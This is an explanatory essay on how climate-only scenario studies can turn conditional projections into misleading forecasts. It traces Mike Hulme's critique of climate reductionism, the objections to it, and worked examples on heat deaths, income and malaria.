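# How scenario planning reduces the future to climate, and how forecasters can avoid it

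## What scenarios, projections and forecasts are, and what it means to reduce them to climate

Scenario planning means writing several different accounts of how the future could go and checking a plan against each. Military planners developed it after the Second World War, and oil companies took it up later. Climate researchers have relied on it since 1990, as Pedersen, Gomes and colleagues recount in *Science-policy* (2025). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published its first report that year.

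Many causes of change will shape the world of 2050, among them population, income, technology, war and the climate. Researchers call these causes drivers. Much of the research on the coming decades changes only one driver, applying the climate of 2050 or 2100 to today's society. The geographer Mike Hulme named this habit climate reductionism in *Reducing the future to climate* (2011), meaning that analysts isolate climate from the other causes of social change and then use it as the main predictor of the future. Human-caused warming is real and does great harm, but forecasters still have to estimate how much harm it will do to people who will live differently from people today.

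### A claim about the coast

*Sea level much higher than assumed in most coastal hazard assessments* (Seeger and Minderhoud, March 2026) showed that most studies of coastal flooding start from the wrong water level. Many earlier studies took sea level from the geoid, a calculated surface that marks where a motionless ocean would lie under gravity alone. The real sea is higher than that along many coasts, above all in Southeast Asia and the Indo-Pacific. The University of Cologne said in a press release that after one metre of relative sea-level rise, up to 132 million people "will fall below sea level", 68 percent more than the older method suggested. Relative rise is measured against the land, which is itself sinking in many river deltas.

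The claim contains no date. On most coasts a metre of rise will take the rest of this century or longer, and a count without a year can only cover people where they live now. Over those decades some coastal cities will grow by millions and others may empty. The claim also leaves out coastal defences. A large part of the Netherlands already lies below sea level, and defences keep it dry. PreventionWeb, a United Nations site on disaster risk, noted in its account of the study that whether the land floods depends on coastal protection, which Seeger and Minderhoud did not examine. The climate scientist Robert Kopp told Gizmodo that migration and coastal defences will probably affect future coastal risk more than the choice of starting water level does.

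Seeger and Minderhoud set out to correct a measurement, and holding the population constant is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the water level. Nature Asia (2026) kept the condition in its summary, describing "a hypothetical 1 m" of rise. A reader who takes 132 million as the number of people who will lose their homes is misreading the study.

Work of this kind is a climate-only study: its authors change the future climate and hold society at its present state.

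### Dropping the "if"

Most researchers use the IPCC's definitions. The IPCC's *Annex II* (2022), the glossary to its report on climate impacts, defines a scenario as a plausible description of how the future may develop, based on a consistent set of assumptions about the main drivers and how they relate. A scenario has no probability attached. An author can describe a world that grows rich quickly on coal, or one that splits into hostile blocs, without predicting that it will happen.

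A projection is the result of running such assumptions through a model or calculation, such as how much temperature rises if emissions follow a given path. It can be sound even if the assumptions don't come true. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a probability given or implied. The IPCC likewise defines a climate forecast as an attempt to estimate how the climate will actually evolve, and a climate projection as the simulated response to a scenario of emissions or concentrations, in wording that the California utilities regulator CPUC reproduces in a reference sheet.

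Getting from a projection to a forecast takes one more step, which is to put a probability on the "if". Write A for the assumptions and X for the outcome. The projection supplies P(X | A), the probability of X should A hold. The forecast is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a region's harvest would fail with probability 0.8 if the world warmed by 2°C by 2050, and with probability 0.2 otherwise. A forecaster who thinks that much warming has a 50% chance of happening should put the chance of failure at 0.5. A forecaster who reports 0.8 instead has implicitly assumed that the warming is certain.

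Headlines often turn projections into forecasts by leaving out their conditions. The University of Oxford's *Global population living with extreme heat to double by 2050* (2026) projects that 3.79 billion people will live with extreme heat by 2050 if the world reaches 2.0°C of warming above pre-industrial levels, but its headline omits the warming condition. The omission probably does little damage here, because the researchers expect most of the impact to come early, as warming passes 1.5°C.

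Population growth also drives the number, though. Down To Earth's *Nearly half of world's population to face extreme heat by 2050* gives the study's figures as 1.54 billion people, or 23 percent of humanity, in 2010 and 3.79 billion, or 41 percent, in 2050. The count rises by 146 percent but the share by only 78 percent, and population growth accounts for the difference. Dividing the counts by the shares gives a world population of about 6.7 billion in 2010 and 9.2 billion in 2050, so if the share had stayed at 23 percent, growth alone would have raised the count to about 2.1 billion. Even the share is not a clean measure of warming, since it rises whenever the population of hot countries grows faster than that of cool ones. The Oxford researchers let population change along with temperature, so their study is not climate-only, but a reader of the headline cannot tell how much of the doubling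 comes from each.

Climate researchers usually start from an emission scenario, which rests on assumptions about population, economic growth, technology, energy and land use. They convert the emissions into greenhouse gas concentrations and use a climate model to estimate the resulting warming. Other researchers then feed that warming into models of crops, coasts, health or income to estimate the impacts.

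Society therefore enters at the start of the chain. A climate-only study leaves it out by the end, so it takes emissions from the economy of a future world and estimates their impacts on today's people. The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five standard accounts of how world society could develop to 2100, let researchers assume the same society throughout. Even people close to the chain find it hard to follow. Pedersen and colleagues surveyed the officials who act as national contact points for the UN climate convention. Of the 44 who answered a question about emission scenarios, nine had heard of them but were unsure what they express, and three did not know them at all. This is a rough indication at best, because the officials rated their own knowledge and only 57 of the 278 contacted took any part.

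### Why the same heatwave kills different numbers of people

Warming does its harm through events such as floods, droughts and heatwaves, and the amount of harm depends on who is in the way and what state they are in. The IPCC accordingly separates three things. A hazard is a physical event or trend that may cause harm. Exposure is the presence of people, or of things they value, in places where the hazard could reach them. Vulnerability is their propensity to come to harm when it does. De Ruiter and van Loon (2022), in *The challenges of dynamic vulnerability and how to assess it*, define risk as the product of the three:

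risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability.

In an invented example, the same five-day heatwave, with 40°C every afternoon, hits two towns of 50,000 people. The first town has 5,000 residents over 75. Nearly all of them have air conditioning, and the council phones those who live alone. They die at a rate of two in 10,000, which is one death. The second town has 10,000 residents over 75, many of them in top-floor flats with no cooling, and on the third day the power fails. They die at a rate of two in 1,000, which is twenty deaths. The hazard is the same in both towns, but the second has twice the exposure and ten times the vulnerability, so it has twenty times the deaths.

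Real differences between countries follow the same pattern. The Climate Impact Lab, a research group that estimates the costs of warming, reported in July 2026 that climate change will cause about 430,000 additional deaths a year by 2050, with ten times as many in poor countries as in rich ones, according to IANS's *Extreme Heat Deaths Soar in Poor Nations Lacking Cooling* (2026). The group estimates 377,000 deaths a year in 18 countries, home to 676 million people, where extreme heat coincides with very little expected growth in energy supply. Banerji's *Climate change could bring more air conditioning for the rich* (2026), which covers the same report, describes rich countries responding to the heat by buying more cooling.

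Vulnerability also changes over time, sometimes within a single disaster. De Ruiter and van Loon describe the drought that brought Cape Town close to turning off its taps in 2018. Wealthier households had used the most water and had to cut back the most, but many could drill private wells, and they ended the drought less vulnerable than before. People in the townships faced restrictive water meters and much higher prices, and ended it more vulnerable. De Ruiter and van Loon note that social scientists have known for decades that vulnerability shifts like this, yet disaster risk assessments seldom allow for it, partly because the data are poor.

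Even the hazard depends on more than climate. Cities hold heat, and they hold more of it as they spread. *Urbanization increases heat stress urban dwellers, on top of global warming* (ten Brinke, 2020) summarises a study which estimates that by 2050 urban expansion may warm cities as much as global climate change does, or more. The estimate extrapolates past patterns of city growth and applies only to urban land. But two or three billion more people will live on that land by then, so a forecaster who takes future heat from a global climate model alone will miss part of the heat they feel.

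### Compared with what?

Forecasters measure change against one of two baselines. The first is today. The second is a future in which population, incomes and buildings keep changing but the climate stays as it is. The same forecast can show an increase against one baseline and a decrease against the other. (In research on climate policy, "baseline" often means a future without new climate policies.)

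Go back to the second town. Suppose that by 2050 it has 15,000 residents over 75, that cooling has cut their risk of dying in any given heatwave by 60 percent, and that warming has made the typical heatwave two and a half times as deadly. The deaths in one such heatwave are then:

| | Society of today | Society of 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate of today | 20 | 12 |
| Climate of 2050 | 50 | 30 |

Climate change adds 18 deaths, because the 2050 society would have 12 without it and 30 with it. The town will have 10 more deaths than now, because the total rises from 20 to 30. A climate-only study uses only the left-hand column, which gives a figure of 30 extra deaths. All three subtractions are correct, but they measure different changes.

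If cooling had cut the risk by 80 percent instead, the 2050 heatwave would kill 15 people. Climate change would still add nine deaths, but the town would be safer than it is today. With no extra cooling, the toll would be 75, above the climate-only figure of 50. Assuming society stays the same can therefore make the future look worse or better than it will be.

Writers confuse the baselines most often when they discuss income. *The economic commitment of climate change* (2024), a paper in *Nature*, projected an income reduction of 19 percent within 26 years "relative to a baseline without climate impacts". The World Economic Forum (2024) described this by asking readers how they would feel if their salary "was about to be cut by 20%". A salary cut is a loss relative to today's income, but the projected reduction is relative to what incomes would otherwise have become. If incomes grew by 2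 percent a year without the damage, an income of 100 would reach about 167 after 26 years. Taking off 19 percent leaves about 136, which is still a third more than today. Incomes would fall below today's level only if growth without the damage were below roughly 0.8 percent a year.

The paper that gave the 19 percent figure was retracted in December 2025 after two published critiques, and its authors said they would submit a new version, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025). The same confusion arises with other figures. Eos reported on a different study, which projected that global income would "fall by nearly a quarter" by 2100 if nobody curbs emissions. Readers cannot tell from that phrase whether the fall is from today's income or from a higher one that people would otherwise have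 had.

### Equal footing

The remedy for a climate-only study is to give every driver the same care and the same freedom to vary. A forecaster who considers three levels of warming also considers a range of possible futures for population, income and cooling, with evidence for each, and does not hold any of them at its present value for convenience. Treating the drivers equally does not require that they all turn out to matter equally, or that warming matter less.

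Warming may well be the largest driver of change. Where the other drivers barely move, as the Climate Impact Lab expects of electricity supply in its 18 countries, a growing hazard will account for most of the change. Warming can also dominate where people have no affordable defence, as on some low coral islands. Recent data on heat deaths already suggest this. *Record heat-related deaths in 2023, WHO-partnered report finds* (Global Issues, 2026) gives the Lancet Countdown's estimate that a record 710,000 people died from heat in 2023, with more than seven in ten of those deaths attributable to human-caused climate change. The Lancet Countdown is a yearly assessment of climate and health produced with the World Health Organization.

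Other causes can account for more than the remaining three in ten deaths, because when causes multiply, each can account for most of the deaths. Most of the victims would have lived without the warming, and many of those same people would also have lived with a cool room and somebody to check on them.

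## Mike Hulme's argument and the objections to it

Mike Hulme came to his criticism from inside climate research. He worked in the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia, contributed to the IPCC's second and third assessments, and founded the Tyndall Centre for Climate Change Research. He has been at Cambridge since 2017 and is professor of human geography there. Hulme named climate reductionism in a 2011 paper in *Osiris*, a history of science journal, and most of the paper is history. By the middle of the twentieth century, scholars had largely stopped explaining societies by their climates. Hulme wanted to know why, a few decades later, researchers were again treating climate as the key to how people would live.

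### Two opposite mistakes

Hulme starts from the facts that climate affects what people grow, how they work and what dangers they face, and that people also resist its effects, by insulating their houses and inventing ways to live where the weather would otherwise stop them. A theory that leaves out either fact goes wrong. Climate determinism leaves out the resistance, and so treats climate as the universal cause of how individuals think and how societies organise themselves. Climate indeterminism leaves out the influence, and so gives climate only a minor role in human affairs. He writes that geographers have at times been the most guilty of determinism, and historians of indeterminism.

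Hulme says little more about indeterminism, but a forecaster who overcorrects for climate reductionism will fall into it. A forecast of harvests in 2050 that covers seed, fertiliser and trade in detail but assumes 1990 rainfall is as lopsided as one that considers only climate.

Ellsworth Huntington (1876–1947), a geographer at Yale, did the most to popularise climate determinism. He drew on studies of American factory workers to argue that people produce most at 20°C and 60 percent humidity. He thought civilisations also needed a similar climate to give people the energy to build and sustain them. In the 1920s he was influenced by the American eugenics movement. Determinists held that tropical heat made people lazy and that the changeable weather of the middle latitudes made them vigorous, and this ranking served to justify the rule of northern empires over tropical colonies. The anthropologist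 Franz Boas complained that Huntington's simple statistics gave his claims only a fig leaf of science. Even if the findings about factory workers were sound, they would not explain why some states last longer than others.

Huntington looked for climate's influence on the past. Sydney Markham, a British politician, applied the doctrine to the future in *Climate and the Energy of Nations* (1942), using climate to foresee how power would shift between Russia, China, America and Europe. By then many academic geographers had abandoned determinism. Scholars date its collapse anywhere from about 1920 to the middle of the century, and disagree about the cause. The Marxist geographer Richard Peet thought the doctrine lost its use once the First World War had settled who would dominate the world. Many geographers turned instead to possibilism, the view that an environment offers people options and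 leaves them to choose. But Austin Miller was still blaming monotonous tropical climates for making people lazy in the eighth edition of his standard climatology textbook, in 1953.

### From a doctrine to a method

Climate reductionism is a way of designing a study, and a researcher can practise it without believing in determinism, the view that climate decides people's fate. The researcher finds a past relationship between some feature of the climate and an outcome such as crop yield, income or violence, then uses a climate model's projections of that feature to predict the outcome. The researcher leaves out other causes, sometimes because they matter less and sometimes only because they are harder to predict. Climate is then the only thing that changes, so it accounts for every change in the predicted outcome.

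Hulme discusses two cases, both from 2008. In the first, the economists Melissa Dell, Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied temperature and income in more than 180 nations for the US National Bureau of Economic Research. They reported that a 1°C higher average temperature is associated with about 8 percent lower income per person. Rich and poor countries responded differently, so the economists suggested that future climate change may substantially widen the income gap between these countries. Hulme objects that they reduced everything that makes an economy grow or stagnate to a relationship between temperature and income, and then used projected warming to describe the coming century.

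Such a relationship leaves much of a country's future income undetermined. If a country warms by 2°C over fifty years, applying the 8 percent twice puts its income about 15 percent below what it would otherwise have been. If the economy would have grown by 1 percent a year without the warming, people end up with 1.4 times their present income. At 3 percent a year, they end up with 3.7 times. The temperature relationship accounts for the 15 percent reduction but not for the gap between 1.4 and 3.7, which is most of what a forecaster of living standards wants to know.

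However, Dell and her colleagues estimated something a forecaster needs, and they hedged their conclusion about the future. Hulme's criticism applies to anyone who treats the 15 percent as an account of the country's prospects, but they don't go that far in the passages he quotes.

Hulme's second example is clearer. In a study of the geopolitics of climate change, Peter Halden, a political scientist at the Swedish Defence Research Agency, took the IPCC's projected climate for 2050 as given. He declined to describe the politics of 2050, an exercise he considered "flawed at best and approaching hubris at worst", and assumed that the social and political order of his own day would continue. Hulme objects that this lets climate models determine the future and treats humanity as passive and static.

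By being cautious, Halden also implicitly forecasts that politics will stay the same for 42 years, which is improbable. An analyst who assumed the same in 1966 would have predicted that in 2008 the Soviet Union would still exist, Germany would still be divided and China would still be desperately poor.

### Epistemological slippage

Hulme attributes this to what he calls epistemological slippage, in which the authority to predict passes from one field of knowledge to another without a theory or analysis to justify the transfer. Climate modellers have equations for the atmosphere and the ocean, and they produce numbers for 2050 that other researchers find credible. People who study society have nothing comparable. An analyst therefore reasons that many things will change but only the climate comes with good numbers, so it is sensible to calculate what those numbers mean for society. The result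 is also a number, and readers trust it as they trusted the climate model, although much of what decides the outcome lies outside that model. Hulme thinks the transfer is almost accidental and does not require an ideological motive.

The slippage makes a forecast look more precise than it is. Suppose a climate model predicts the number of damaging floods in a region in 2050 to within 25%, and each flood could by then do anywhere from half to twice as much damage as it does now, depending on what people build and where. Total damage could then be anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.5 times the central estimate. An analyst who keeps the damage per flood at today's level will report a range of 0.75 to 1.25, which looks like a better forecast only because it omits the larger uncertainty.

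Hulme includes his own work in the criticism. One of his examples is a 2002 paper he co-authored, which he cites for its calculation of how many people climate change will leave hungry or short of water.

### How the habit formed

Hulme traces the slippage to three developments between the 1960s and the 1990s. By the 1960s, geographers' bad experience with determinism had made them distrust any grand theory of climate and society. In the 1970s, drought in Africa and worries about food and energy revived interest in the subject, mostly among historians such as Emmanuel Le Roy Ladurie and atmospheric scientists such as Reid Bryson. They produced serious work on the past, but no theory that could be used for prediction.

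In the same years, a new community of climate modellers grew up in a few research centres in the United States, Britain and Germany. They began by extending weather-forecasting programs, and over time they added oceans, chemistry and living things. By 1988, a NASA committee under Francis Bretherton aimed to understand and simulate the entire Earth system. Politicians wanted the results, first because of the Cold War and later because of global warming. In the 1990s, the debate over whether humans were changing the climate was largely about whether the models were credible, because both sides could see how much political weight the models carried.

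The remaining development is the one for which Hulme has documents. Governments wanted to know what warming would do to people, and the researchers who wrote the manuals for answering them gave society much less room than climate. The geographer Robert Kates wrote the chapter on method in a 1985 handbook of climate impact assessment. He drew two diagrams. In the impact model, an arrow runs from a change in climate straight to its effect on people. In the interaction model, the effect is the joint product of climate and society. In symbols, with I for the impact, C for climate and S for society, the two are

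impact model: I = f(C)

interaction model: I = f(C, S).

Kates judged that nearly all attempts at impact assessment used the impact model. He attributed this partly to the isolation of the disciplines from each other, and partly to how much less effort had gone into studying the interaction of climate and society than into studying climate. He acknowledged that joining a model of the global climate to an analysis of population or energy was difficult because it meant integrating "scientific apples and oranges", and nobody had yet comprehensively studied how to do it.

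Martin Parry and Timothy Carter published a popular guide to the IPCC's method in 1998. The fourth of the method's seven steps was to choose scenarios of the future. Their 23-page chapter on scenarios gave more than 14 pages to the future climate and fewer than 3 to representing social change. They warned that society and the economy would change even if the climate did not, but gave readers little help in acting on that warning.

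A page count is a crude measure, because output from climate models takes a lot of explaining and a guide can only describe methods that exist. But Hulme has other evidence that the problem went beyond one book. By his account, the IPCC made no systematic attempt in its first twelve years to develop scenarios of social, cultural or political change, and such scenarios became prominent in impact studies only after its 2000 report on emissions scenarios. In 2001, IPCC authors wrote that many recent impact studies had not represented socioeconomic change satisfactorily. In 2005, reviewers of the UK Climate Impacts Programme found that researchers had seldom managed to include alternative social futures and preferred to explore "climate-only" impacts.

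Hulme also offers a cultural explanation, that a pessimistic West has lost confidence in the future and finds it easy to hand its fate to forces beyond its control. He cites a handful of sociologists in support and concedes that one of them, Frank Furedi, holds a contested position. His history of the methods does not depend on this explanation.

### Covid-19, climatism and geopolitics

In April 2020, Hulme's *Do Not Reduce the Future to Covid-19* applied the argument to epidemic models. Modellers leave things out for good reasons, so any prediction from a model is partial and depends on its assumptions. The epidemic models estimated deaths from the virus, but they did not cover cancer patients whose operations hospitals had postponed, people too frightened to visit an emergency department, domestic abuse under lockdown, or the effects of a depression. A government that based its decisions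 on the modelled deaths alone would be treating a small part of the future as the whole. The same mistake can therefore occur outside climate forecasting, wherever one cause has a good model and the others do not.

Hulme mainly criticised forecasts in 2011, but in the 2020 essay he criticised decisions, comparing a policy built around a single count of deaths with one built around a single global temperature.

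He went further in *Climate Change Isn't Everything* (2023), where he described an ideology he called climatism. Volker Hahn quotes the definition in The Honest Broker, a newsletter run by the policy scholar Roger Pielke Jr. Climatism is the settled belief that human-caused climate change is the dominant explanation of social, economic and ecological phenomena. Believers come to think that people must stop climate change before they can solve other complex problems.

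The New Atlantis' *Warm Planet, Cool Heads*, a favourable review by Nicholas Clairmont, retells several of the book's cases. One is Cyclone Aila, which devastated parts of Bangladesh in 2009. Many people blamed the devastation primarily on climate change, but Hulme attributes it largely to unmaintained embankments and rapid migration into the most vulnerable coastal areas. Dams on the major rivers and the pumping of salty groundwater for irrigation worsened it. Other cases concern the harm done by aiming at a single target. Hundreds of millions of poor people cook over wood, coal or dung. Stoves that burn liquefied petroleum gas would cut emissions and lethal smoke, but, according to Hulme, commitments to net-zero emissions have led international bodies to shun projects that use a petroleum fuel.

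In *Geopolitics, History and Climate Change*, a January 2025 essay that Pielke also published, Hulme applied the criticism to his own earlier views. For more than half of his forty-year career, he had thought it self-evident that climate change would force nations to reshape their relations. He now says he had this "the wrong way round". He traces the mistake to the decade from 1985 to 1995, when the Cold War ended and it was easy to imagine nations uniting behind the science, much as they had agreed to protect the ozone layer. After that, the 2009 Copenhagen summit failed, China rose, Russia went to war in Ukraine and world demand for energy kept growing. He writes that climate has changed over those forty years, but geopolitics, demography and culture have changed more.

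This is useful evidence because Hulme checked his own forecast, which was based on a single driver, against events. He had good information about warming but was wrong about the politics. However, this is only one forecast over one period. There is no common unit for comparing a change in temperature with a change in the balance of power, and the next forty years will bring more warming than the last forty if emissions stay high. His new conclusion that power and interests win out could also become reductionist, with geopolitics replacing climate as the single driver.

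### Holding other things equal

One objection is that Hulme has mistaken a standard technique for an error. On this view, researchers in every field hold some things constant to measure others, and doing so is not forecasting.

Hulme's own list of offending claims gives the objection some force. It includes an estimate that 15 to 37 percent of species will be "committed to extinction", which the biologists who made it explicitly presented as conditional on mid-range warming scenarios for 2050. It also includes the Global Humanitarian Forum's 2009 figure of over 300,000 deaths a year from climate change, which was an estimate for that time, not a forecast. Hulme's criticism applies better to Christian Aid's claim that 185 million people in sub-Saharan Africa could die by the end of the century of disease directly attributable to climate change, because that number depends heavily on what happens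 to health care in Africa over some ninety years.

Hulme would reply that the numbers lose their conditions before they reach the public. Clear labelling would help, but readers would still have to pick the right number for their question. In the earlier example of the heatwave town, warming added 30 deaths in today's society and 18 in the society of 2050. A hospital manager who wants to know how the present wards would cope with a worse heatwave should use the 30, and a planner thinking about 2050 should use the 18.

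So the objection succeeds against the broad charge that climate-only studies are bad science. It does not address the narrower complaint that people keep using these studies to answer a question about the future that the studies cannot answer.

### Whether climate should come first

Some researchers accept that everything will change and still think climate deserves priority, because it is more predictable than politics and climate damage is harder to undo.

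Halden relied on the first reason when he refused to speculate about the politics of 2050, and the record of political forecasting supports him. *Reply to Burgess et al* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) notes that even "superforecasters", people picked for their accurate forecasts, cannot reliably predict geopolitical events more than a year ahead. But warming depends on emissions, and emissions depend on growth, technology and politics, which nobody can predict. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a call for research into the worst climate outcomes, puts warming on the present course at between 2.1°C and 3.9°C by 2100. It also cites an estimate that plausibly faster economic growth would make the highest emissions pathway 35 percent more likely.

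Other drivers besides climate also change slowly enough to predict. Nearly everyone who will be over 25 in 2050 is alive today, so forecasters already know a good deal about that year's adult population. Nor is a driver's predictability evidence that it matters most. If nobody can predict the politics of 2050, forecasters need several political scenarios and have no grounds for using only the one in which politics stays the same.

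The argument from irreversibility is better. Kemp and colleagues describe modelling in which about 2°C of warming sets off the loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet, and the ice does not return to its present extent even if temperatures fall back to today's. A recession or a bad government rarely has effects that last as long. In *The risk of climate ruin*, Bettis, Dietz and Silver (2016) compare humanity's position with that of an insurance company. Regulators make insurers hold capital to guard against ruin. Bettis and colleagues think governments should likewise decide how large a chance of the worst outcome they will accept, and set emissions accordingly.

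This is a strong argument for cutting emissions, and Hulme, who accepts that climate change is real and that it kills, does not dispute that. But it should not change what a forecaster expects. A family can insure its house against fire every year and still plan on the house being there. Similarly, a government can make climate a high spending priority while its forecasters, for a given question, give most of their attention to population or war.

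The period under study also matters. Someone forecasting coastlines in 2300 has a much better reason to start with climate than someone forecasting incomes in 2040, because melting ice sheets keep raising the sea for centuries.

### Whether the SSPs have solved the problem

Hulme finished his paper before researchers had the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), so a critic can fairly say that the fault he describes has since disappeared. Researchers can now take population and income projections from an SSP and vary them alongside temperature.

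Researchers do not always use the social projections available to them, such as the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs). *Climate Endgame* uses a social projection in one map but not in another. For the first, Kemp and colleagues combined temperatures around 2070 under a fairly high emissions pathway with one SSP's population projection for the same period. They found that about 2 billion people would live where the average annual temperature exceeds 29°C, compared with 30 million now. For the second, they compared the heat of 2070 with an index of how fragile states were in 2021. The overlap is striking, and they warn of a possible belt of instability if the fragile states do not become much more stable. They acknowledge that the index is a rough proxy because it measures only present fragility.

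The difference probably reflects what was available. Demographers had projected population under each SSP, and anyone could lay those projections over a temperature map. Kemp and colleagues call the index of present fragility one of the more robust measures available to them. Kates's interaction model is much easier to apply to the parts of society that have been quantified.

Some recent work, such as the 2026 study of sea level, still holds even population fixed. The SSPs have removed an excuse for holding society fixed, and a large share of the problem with it, but a forecaster still has to check which parts of society vary in each study.

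### Overstatement, and help for deniers

Reviewers who sympathise with climate campaigning found Hulme's 2023 book less convincing than the problem it describes. Earthbound Report's *Climate Change Isn’t Everything, by Mike Hulme* (2023) is the most useful of these reviews because its writer accepts the point about reductionism and admits having been guilty of it. But the writer thinks that the full ideology is fairly rare and almost entirely confined to activists, and that journalists who blame climate too quickly do so more from laziness than belief. Hulme wrote that contemporary politics was shrinking to the single goal of net-zero emissions, which the reviewer finds hard to reconcile with governments that have resisted climate action and drop their targets at any excuse.

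Hulme's 2025 essay supports the reviewer on this point. It describes forty years in which great powers pursued their interests and climate policy had to fit around them. The essay and the book are consistent only if climatism has influenced what campaigners, charities and officials say much more than what states do. In that case it is a weaker ideology than the book suggests.

Earthbound Report also points out that Hulme breaks his own definition. He complains that armed forces have adopted climatism, citing their description of climate change as a "threat multiplier". But that phrase means that warming makes existing tensions worse, so it describes two causes acting together. This is closer to Kates's interaction model than to a belief that climate explains everything.

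Simon Maxwell, a development economist and former director of the Overseas Development Institute in London, thought the book mainly overstated its case and worried that it would help climate deniers. In the closing paragraph that Hulme reprinted under the title *Climate Change Isn’t Everything, But It Is Quite A Lot!* (2023), Maxwell points to the yearly UN reports on how far emissions are from the Paris temperature targets. He also cites new research showing more extreme weather and a fast-shrinking carbon budget, the amount people can still emit within a given limit on warming. He wrote that a person need not be a climatist to find these signs worrying. Hulme replied briefly that he had evidently not fully convinced Maxwell but was glad Maxwell had engaged seriously with the book.

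Hulme expected the second complaint. In the book he imagines a reader telling him that he sounds just like a climate denier, and he repeats that human-caused climate change is a well-established fact. The worry is still reasonable. One reader wrote beneath Hulme's 2025 essay that he saw no evidence that the world needed to decarbonise, which Hulme does not believe and had not written. One comment cannot show that the essay changed anybody's mind, and an argument is not false because people with mistaken views agree with it. But the comment gives forecasters a practical reason to put the estimated effect of climate beside the effects of other causes, with a number for each where possible, so that nobody reads "other things matter too" as "climate does not matter".

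The objections leave Hulme's 2011 argument about method largely intact, and anyone can check it against the manuals and the studies. His claim that an ideology has captured public life needs evidence about what politicians and journalists believe, and the reviewers who know the campaigning world best do not recognise what he describes.

### Whether researchers neglect catastrophe

Hulme worries that people exaggerate what climate will do. In *Climate Endgame*, Luke Kemp, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and ten co-authors raise the opposite concern. They argue that researchers have concentrated on warming of 1.5°C and 2°C and paid little attention to 3°C or more, which they call extreme climate change, or to how its effects could spread from one system to another. In a review of 2,143 papers on health and climate change, only 189, or 9 percent, included a dedicated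 discussion of more extreme health effects or of systemic risks such as famine and conflict.

The neglect matters because harm need not grow in step with temperature. Kemp and colleagues cite a study of the four regions that grow most of the world's maize, in which the yearly chance of a production loss of more than 10 percent rises from 7 percent at 2°C of warming to 86 percent at 4°C. The hottest outcomes are also hard to rule out. The IPCC's best estimate of climate sensitivity, the warming that follows from a doubling of carbon dioxide, is 3°C, but Kemp and colleagues take from its figures an 18 percent chance that the true value exceeds 4.5°C. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the ways humanity could end, says the IPCC's narrower likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C suggests that catastrophic outcomes are less likely than they once seemed, though thawing permafrost and other feedbacks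 leave a lot of uncertainty.

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, replied that researchers already dwell on extremes. The two highest emissions scenarios, which they regard as implausible, account for about half of scenario mentions in recent IPCC reports on impacts. A more plausible high-end pathway leads to 2.1°C to 3.5°C of warming by 2100, and they cite economic damage of roughly 2 to 15 percent of world output for that range. Even in the SSP with the poorest growth prospects, income per person more than doubles by 2100 in most countries, and an income that doubled and then fell by 15 percent would still be 1.7 times today's.

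They also cite, as a warning, the forecasts of catastrophic overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s, which helped bring about forced sterilisation in several countries and China's one-child policy. Those forecasts reduced the future to population, much as Hulme says others now reduce it to climate.

Kemp and colleagues answered that how often papers mention a scenario does not show how carefully researchers have studied catastrophe. They agree that the highest emissions now look unlikely, but argue that the temperatures linked to them could still occur if the planet responds more strongly than expected or people go on emitting for longer. They also distrust the models behind the damage figures. On the political danger, they point out that research into nuclear winter, the cold and dark that might follow a nuclear war, strengthened campaigns for disarmament.

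In another letter, *Connecting disciplines and decades*, Kelman (2022) pointed out that earlier researchers had already developed theories of rare disasters, and that climate change is one of many environmental and social changes. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) accepted in *Reply to Kelman* that the subject has a long history and that people with different values will judge risks differently, but defended their use of tipping points, the thresholds beyond which a change becomes abrupt or irreversible. In a further letter, *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022) feared that the research would make climate change look unsolvable and leave people hopeless. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) denied in *Reply to Bhowmik et al* that there is any tension between democratic climate action and the study of extreme risks.

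The most interesting part of the exchange for a forecaster is a short calculation in the reply to Burgess. Kemp and colleagues list five places where things could go badly wrong: human emissions, the planet's response to them, the impacts, the fragility of societies, and the way people react. Give each a 99 percent chance of passing without catastrophe and treat them as independent. The chance that at least one fails is then

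1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.049,

or about 5 percent. The 1 percent is an assumption for illustration, and the authors say themselves that the five are not independent. If the five failures always came together, the total would be 1 percent. If a failure in one place makes the next more likely, the individual chances are higher than 1 percent and so is the total. The 5 percent is therefore no estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

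The list is sound, and it weakens the case against Hulme, because emissions, fragility and human reactions are all facts about society. Kemp and colleagues insist that moderate warming could end in disaster if societies are brittle enough. By their reasoning, a world that warms by 2.5°C while its governments fight each other and ban food exports could fare worse than one that warms by 3.5°C and keeps trading. They want researchers to study climate together with geopolitics, technology, inequality and new weapons. They do correct Hulme on the range of futures a forecaster should consider, since a forecaster who varies every driver only around its most likely value will miss the disasters.

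## What forecasts get wrong when only the climate changes

Malaria is the best test of a climate-only forecast. The disease depends closely on temperature, and health workers in Africa have measured it for more than a century while governments fought it with varying success, so researchers can estimate how much of the change in malaria came from the climate. The records for hunger, poverty, war and migration are much poorer.

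### Malaria and a century of warming

Both the malaria parasite and the mosquitoes that carry it need warmth. In laboratories, the deadliest form of malaria spreads most easily at about 25°C and hardly at all below 16°C or above 34°C, so the risk in cool highlands should rise as they warm. Early modellers forecast that climate change would put 60 percent more people at risk by 2020, according to *The rise and fall of infectious disease in a warmer world* (2016). Warming did help malaria spread to higher altitudes on some mountains, but the disease did not spread into western Europe or the United States.

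Gething and colleagues compared the extent of malaria around 1900 with its extent in 2007 in *Climate change and the global malaria recession* (2010). The disease had retreated almost everywhere while the world warmed by about 0.7°C. Other researchers expected future warming to have an effect at least ten times smaller than this retreat, and up to a hundred times smaller than what nets, drugs and other controls could achieve if countries used them fully. Peter Gething, then at Oxford, told BBC News that the climate link was an "unwelcome distraction" (*Climate change is 'distraction' on malaria spread*, 2010).

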